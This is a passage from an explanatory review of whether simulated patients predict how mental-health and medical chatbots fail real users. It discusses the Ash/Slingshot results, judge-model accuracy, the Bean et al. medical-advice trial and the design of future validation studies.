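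The simulation put the three original chatbots in the right order, and at nearly the right level. A team that dropped the new training after seeing the simulated results would also have spared real users a worse chatbot. But the experiment is discouraging for anyone who hopes to train on simulated conversations, because the company trained its chatbots on simulated failures to prevent failures, and the one clear effect on real users was that failures increased.

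### What GPT-5 counted as a failure

All of these percentages rely on GPT-5 to identify failures. One human annotator checked 100 real sessions and agreed with 42 of the 93 failures GPT-5 had flagged (45.2%). The annotator found 49 failures in total, so GPT-5 had missed seven. A larger share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's flags were correct (63.6%), but it missed 21 of the 49 failures.

The annotator therefore disagreed with more than half of the failures GPT-5 flagged. If the same proportion held everywhere, the true failure rate would be nearer 1.6% than 3.02%. This weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because GPT-5 labelled both the real and the simulated conversations, and overcounting by a constant factor would not change the chatbots' ranking.

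However, using the same labeller for real and simulated conversations can inflate the correlation. GPT-5's false alarms were concentrated in subjective judgements, such as whether a reply lacked empathy or was sycophantic. If GPT-5 tends to penalise the effusive style of one version of Ash, it will mark that version down with both real and simulated users, whatever they write, and this will raise the correlation. Some of the 0.82 may therefore reflect how consistently GPT-5 reacts to the chatbots' style. Having clinicians label a sample of both kinds of conversation would show how much.

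The failures that matter most are too rare to affect these figures. Not following the crisis protocol is one of more than 35 kinds of failure, and a simulator could match the overall failure rate almost perfectly without ever producing the guarded hint of suicidal thoughts that a chatbot is likely to miss. The researchers have enough real conversations to look for such cases, but outsiders can't check because the data is too sensitive to release. The code is public, so another company could repeat the study with its own users.

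### A randomised study of medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared simulated and human participants in a much larger experiment and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The participants were looking for a diagnosis and a decision about where to seek care, not counselling, and doctors could mark both answers as right or wrong. The study still bears on counselling because it examines what happens when a chatbot can produce the right answer but a person has to elicit it.

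The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

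When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people without a chatbot. Both groups chose the right course of action about equally often, in around 43% of cases.

Relevant information was lost at several points in the conversations. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important symptoms, and the rest came out later in only seven of those. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little room to suggest other causes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but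 the model advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. The chatbots did better with these simulated participants than with people. The simulated results also did not reproduce the variability of the human results, and correlated only weakly with them. The weak correlation is the more serious problem. A developer could correct for a consistent gap, but good results with simulated participants were a poor guide to which combinations of chatbot and scenario would go well with people.

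The transcripts suggest some reasons. A model with the whole scenario in its prompt can easily report every symptom in a clear order, and it is unlikely to forget one of the chatbot's suggestions before it answers. If all the simulated participants describe a bleed around the brain in nearly the same complete way, the chatbot will probably give them all the same advice, and the test won't reveal that a slight change of wording can lead it to tell someone to rest in bed.

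The human side of this comparison also has a weakness. The participants were not ill and were imagining themselves in a situation they had read about, so the study compares people playing patients with models playing patients. Somebody who really had the headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it at all. The chatbots also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Still, the participants forgot things, misunderstood and ignored advice without being told to, as real users do.

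The simulated participants were prompted rather than trained on real users, so the result agrees with the Slingshot study, in which prompted simulators were too easy to deal with and predicted real failures less well than the refined ones. It is not known whether a simulator trained on real medical conversations would have done better. People may leave out even more in counselling than they did here, because they have more reason to hide a plan for suicide from a chatbot than a stiff neck.

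The second breakdown, between a good suggestion and what the person does with it, matters for audits. An auditor can record whether a chatbot gives the number of a crisis line, but this doesn't show whether the user will ring it. A simulated patient's promise to ring is no evidence that a person would. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before any chatbot gives health advice to the public.

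### Usage data from ChatGPT and Claude

Far fewer people talk to Ash than to general chatbots, and the makers of those chatbots have shared little about the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic did give Transluce some information for its audit. Transluce published a dataset, MHUsage, that describes how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support, in a form meant to protect users' privacy.

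Transluce also used the companies' data, along with labels from human raters and automated tests, to check its simulated patients and judge models. These checks are more demanding than those in most audits, since hardly any other auditor has had real conversations with general chatbots to compare with. However, they test how closely the simulations resemble real conversations, not how well they predict what happens with real users. In the Slingshot study, the second-round simulator gave the best forecasts of which chatbots would fail, even though a detector could easily recognise it.

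Usage data could help auditors estimate how often a chatbot fails real users from its failure rate with simulated patients. Suppose a chatbot encourages delusions in 20% of conversations with simulated patients who have psychosis, and usage data show that one real conversation in 1,000 is with a person in that state. That gives an estimate of 20 such failures per 100,000 real conversations. The 20% applies to real users only if people with psychosis press their beliefs about as hard as the simulated patients do. Someone would have to run the same judge models on real conversations to check it.

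Data of this kind could also show how quickly people disclose suicidal thoughts, if it recorded when in a conversation they first mention them. Auditors could then use evidence to set the proportion of guarded simulated patients, which they now have to guess.

### What a decisive comparison would need

In a convincing test, researchers would run their simulated patients against a set of chatbot versions and publish the predicted failure rates before looking at results with real users. The simulated patients would not be given summaries of the sessions they are supposed to predict. The test would need far more than 14 versions, including several with small changes to the same chatbot, since developers usually have to choose between versions like these.

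The researchers would assign real users to the chatbot versions at random, because otherwise a version that happened to attract people in worse distress would look worse than it is. Clinicians would label the failures without knowing whether a conversation was real or simulated, at least in a sample large enough to check a judge model. The researchers would also run a much cruder test, such as sending each version a fixed list of messages, because a simulator is worth using only if it predicts failures with real users better than that test does.

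Dangerous failures need a separate analysis, which requires many conversations. To distinguish a version that mishandles 2% of crisis conversations from one that mishandles 1%, by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 crisis conversations with each version. If one conversation in 100 involves a crisis, they would need about 230,000 conversations per version. Only a large company has that many, and no company should knowingly assign people in crisis to a chatbot it expects to be worse.

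Testing past versions avoids the ethical problem, because the conversations with real users have already taken place. A company that keeps its old models could run simulated patients against each one and compare the results with its records. An outside group could do the scoring under an agreement similar to Transluce's published template. Supervised trials would allow a similar comparison on a smaller scale. Simulated patients could talk to the version of Therabot used in its trial, and the researchers could check whether the simulations provoke the same kinds of mistake that staff had to correct.

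People also care about whether a chatbot helps its users, not only about failures in its messages. Users could be no better after two months with a chatbot that had few flagged messages, and they could benefit from one that sometimes irritated them. To show that simulated patients predict benefit, researchers would have to compare the simulated patients' improvement with changes in real users' symptoms over weeks. A simulated patient recovers within one or a few conversations, while a real user's recovery depends mostly on what happens between conversations.
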